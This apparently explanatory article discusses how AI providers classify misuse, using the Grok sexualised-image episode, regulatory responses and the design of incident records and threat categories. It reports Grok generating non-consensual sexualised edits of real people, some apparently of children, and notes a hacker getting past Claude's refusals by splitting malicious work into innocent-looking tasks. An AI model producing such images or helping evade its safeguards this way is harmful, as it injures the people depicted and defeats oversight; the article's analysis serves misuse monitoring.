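The acceptable use policy of xAI, Grok's developer, already had a category for this misuse, prohibiting pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The wording left unclear whether bikini images were covered, but the larger failure was in the safeguards. Grok would edit a stranger's photograph without any sign that the stranger had agreed, and nothing reliably stopped sexualised results before they appeared in public. A threat profile of an ordinary user editing a classmate's photograph would have exposed the problem before launch.

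The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and used AI to help classify them. Some 65% were sexualised, and 101 appeared to show children:

4,600,000 × 101 / 20,000 ≈ 23,000 images of children

Sampling error alone means that figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. The group did not examine the prompts, so the 3 million images include an unknown number showing invented people or adults who had consented. *The New York Times* separately estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. That is compatible with the 3 million, because the two estimates cover different periods and different people.

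X began by letting only paying subscribers generate images in replies, on January 9, 2026. This reduced the volume of images and made abusers easier to identify, but subscribers could still use the function, and Grok's separate app still offered it. On January 14, X said it would stop Grok's account on the platform from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers, and would block such images wherever they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised images from most of their requests, even when they said the subject had not consented.

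Regulators had to rely on existing laws. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, partly to find out whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions. These laws mostly concern platforms and illegal content, and none of them banned an AI system merely because it could make the images.

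### A category becomes law

European lawmakers added such a ban to the Digital Omnibus in the months that followed, and it has applied since December 2, 2026. A breach of the AI Act's prohibitions can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can leave a category like "non-consensual intimate imagery" a little vague and let its reviewers work out the boundary, but a law that carries fines needs elements that someone can prove. For an image of an adult, investigators have to ask whether it is realistic, whether the person is identifiable, whether it is intimate and whether the person consented. This excludes cartoons, because they aren't realistic, and invented faces, because they don't identify anyone. For many of the Grok pictures, the outcome would depend on whether a bikini makes an image intimate, which is unclear. Providers in Europe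 therefore need a separate field for each question in their incident records.

The ban also gives monitoring a legal role. A provider's duty covers foreseeable outcomes, and its own incident records may be the best evidence of what it could foresee. This could tempt a company to monitor misuse less closely, but ignorance would be a poor defence now that every developer of image tools can see from Grok what users will try.

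Models with public weights are harder to deal with, because the provider is liable only for what its system makes without significant technical modification. Someone who retrains a downloaded model to misuse it has probably made such a modification, so regulators would have to pursue that person.

### Signs that a list needs revision

A growing "other" class is the easiest sign to measure that the categories need revising. If it rises from 3% of cases to 9% in a few months, somebody should read all of them. The cases may be unrelated, or half may involve one new kind of misuse. Anthropic made conventional weapons a separate part of its threat reporting in 2026, after investigators found people using Claude to develop software for rockets, drones and air-defence suppression.

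Falling agreement between reviewers is another sign that a category needs revising, provided the company measures agreement separately for each category. If agreement drops in every category, the likely cause is new staff or poor training, but if it drops only for impersonation, users are probably doing something the definition doesn't cover.

A category also needs splitting when it contains very different harms. "Surveillance" could cover both the platform in Mali and a man reading his girlfriend's messages, and an average severity for the category would be inaccurate for both. The first case calls for an investigation of a state's contractor, and the second for a refusal and perhaps advice to the victim.

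Most lists classify individual requests, but an agent can carry out a whole operation. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes one Cambodian operation that ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. The individual requests in an operation may fit no harmful category. A Russian buyer of restricted goods made mundane requests to Claude for price quotes and tender documents. An Iranian hacker was refused on nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did better by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Reviewers therefore need a record of the operation as well as of each request. The operation's record should list its goal, its stages, the accounts involved and how much the agent did without a person.

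Any revision to the categories will affect the statistics. If a company moves 30 of last year's 200 fraud cases into a new category for account theft, fraud appears to fall by 15%. To show the effect of the revision, reviewers can label a sample of old cases under both versions of the list and publish both results. They should also keep the original labels and date every definition.

A new misuse category does little until someone writes the rules, trains a filter and takes responsibility for the cases. After its weapons investigations, Anthropic added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Investigators will next have to establish whether those classifiers also catch people who split missile development into many ordinary programming tasks.
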